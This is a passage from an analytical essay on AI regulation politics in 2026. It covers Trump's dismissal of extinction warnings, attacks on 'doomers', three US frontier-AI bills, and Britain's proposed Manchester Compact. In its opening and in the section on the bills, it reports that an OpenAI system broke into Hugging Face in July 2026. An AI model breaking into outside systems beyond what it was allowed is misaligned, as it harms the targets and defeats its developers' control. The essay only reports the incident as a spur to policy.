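The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 gave the scientists the visible incident they had lacked, and by early September calls for limits were widespread. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reports that laboratory staff, American lawmakers and the European Union were among those who called for limits in a single week. Trump, however, said he had no concerns about extinction.

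He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that China was the only one happy about the campaign against AI. These reasons had little to do with how AI systems behave. ABC News reported that share prices slipped the same day at the prospect of a slower build-out. A limit on frontier AI therefore failed in the White House on the same two conditions that had changed before Paris, and there was no cheap substitute for the data centres and chips that investors were paying for. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) reported that the White House still showed little interest on 6 October, after one of the "godfathers" of AI had made the case for regulation in the *Financial Times*.

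Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relays a report that administration officials were quietly splitting over whether to rein in AI. At the end of September, Trump called his voluntary accord with six companies "morally binding", but no one announced a way to enforce it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, attributes the pressure for the accord to the many security incidents and to developers' own calls for slower progress. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described the accord as a start.

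CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump announced the force on 4 October, again after meeting company leaders. By December it had set deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Hinton and Bengio had asked for outside audits for years, but the administration arranged them by negotiating with the companies being audited. Its language also conflicts with the two scientists' position. In September Trump signed an order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order proclaims an era of "Super Intelligence". A year earlier, Hinton and Bengio had asked governments to prohibit superintelligence.

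### The attack on warners as a faction

Trump's allies also attacked the people giving the warnings. His adviser David Sacks describes a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden administration officials. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested September's alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected to the coming elections and competition from open-source AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested someone had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and grouped it with climate change and the investigation into his dealings with Russia.

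It is true that a few donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk and that campaign groups coordinated the open letters, but this is not evidence that the danger is imaginary. The claim of a partisan plot also fits the participants badly. Steve Bannon signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican, had been working on AI legislation with a Democrat since 2023. In September the two pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

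Trump questioned the company leaders' warnings, asking when anyone had ever seen the leaders of an industry call for regulation that could bankrupt them. He took the warnings as a sign of a conspiracy, though others might take them as a sign of sincerity. Wendy Wood had expected much the same suspicion from listeners who find a claim outlandish.

The accusation could also be self-fulfilling. If Republican voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republican politicians will have a reason to avoid it, and before long most of its supporters will be Democrats. Calling Pauling and Oppenheimer communist sympathisers similarly let officials avoid discussing fallout and the hydrogen bomb on their merits.

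### The bills of December 2026

Congress had many AI bills in September but no timetable for voting on them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, lists Kennedy's proposal with Sanders's ban on superintelligence and Hawley's safety bill, and reports senators saying that none of them was advancing. By early December three more detailed proposals had appeared. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

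| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, including for internal use |
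| Limits on the pace of progress | None | None | The government may set them |

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It would also let the government require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully involved in AI research, so officials could in effect forbid fully automating that research.

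The MONITOR Act's requirement for approval before release resembles Hinton's proposal and Bengio's licences. But Hashim and colleagues note that the Act would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does, so it had a more immediate precedent. The SAFE AI Act's most distinctive provisions, embedded evaluators and limits on AI that improves AI, most closely resemble the outline that Amodei published in November. Hinton and Bengio had supported better information about automated research and tools to verify an agreement on its pace, so they may have helped build support for such provisions. The bill's text alone can't show how much its drafters took from Hinton and Bengio and how much from Anthropic.

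The July incident probably did more to change what politicians would support than to put the regulation of advanced AI on their agenda. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act with support from both parties on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted that its system had broken into Hugging Face, so most of the bill must have been written before then. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its sponsors wanted to protect Americans from catastrophic risk, but also to spare companies a patchwork of state rules and keep the United States ahead. Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

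Voters' opinions are a more obvious reason than scientists' warnings for what happened between July and December. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major issue nationwide in the midterm elections. In articles for *Transformer*, Trahan urged Democrats to provide the guardrails voters were asking for, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran told his party to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. Politicians who argue this way may have read Hinton, but they are appealing to voters. The scientists may have helped form voters' opinions, along with news of break-ins, rising electricity bills and fear for jobs, but no poll has separated these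 influences.

None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. Maloy is the only Republican backing any of them, and Trump still opposes federal legislation. Democrats will take control of Congress in January, but overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, about when Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors suggest AI could be carrying out months-long research projects.

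### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

In Britain the head of government is an ally. Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027, and the Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers report incidents quickly.
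- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes such as medicine, and that it stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Reporting and independent checks are specific enough for other countries to see who is complying. The promise that AI does what people want is much harder to check, since no developer can yet guarantee it for the most capable systems. The list does not include licensing, a pause or a limit on the pace of progress, so it falls short of what Bengio asks for and roughly matches what Altman and Amodei asked of the Security Council.

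Burnham also drew his stated reasons mainly from people other than the laureates. He cited conversations with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, and with the heads of AI laboratories. He had spoken to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his announcement. He also pointed to a recent cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, whose speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI. That would be an example of people misusing AI rather than of an AI system escaping its developers, and it is a good reason to improve the ministry's computer security.

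The institute's scientists did supply the technical case. They told Burnham that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof the methods will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Bengio has said much the same for years, and he may have influenced Burnham through the institute, since he sat on the advisory board of the task force that Sunak turned into the institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. This is the kind of lasting influence that Haas described, because the institute has continued after Sunak's government ended and its own name changed.

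Burnham still has to deal with rivalry between states. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September he presented Britain as a go-between that could broker a global agreement. He wants that agreement before any dedicated British law, although members of parliament are pressing for stronger rules at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports. Waiting protects British companies from rules that their competitors escape, but it lets Washington or Beijing decide when Britain legislates. The United States banned CFC sprays in 1978 without waiting for a treaty, and the ban gave its manufacturers a reason to want other countries bound as well.

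The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The Montreal negotiators could offer market access to countries that joined and restrict trade with those that didn't. Burnham has offered other governments the institute's expertise, which is useful to a country that already wants to test its models but gives the United States and China little reason to accept limits on theirs.
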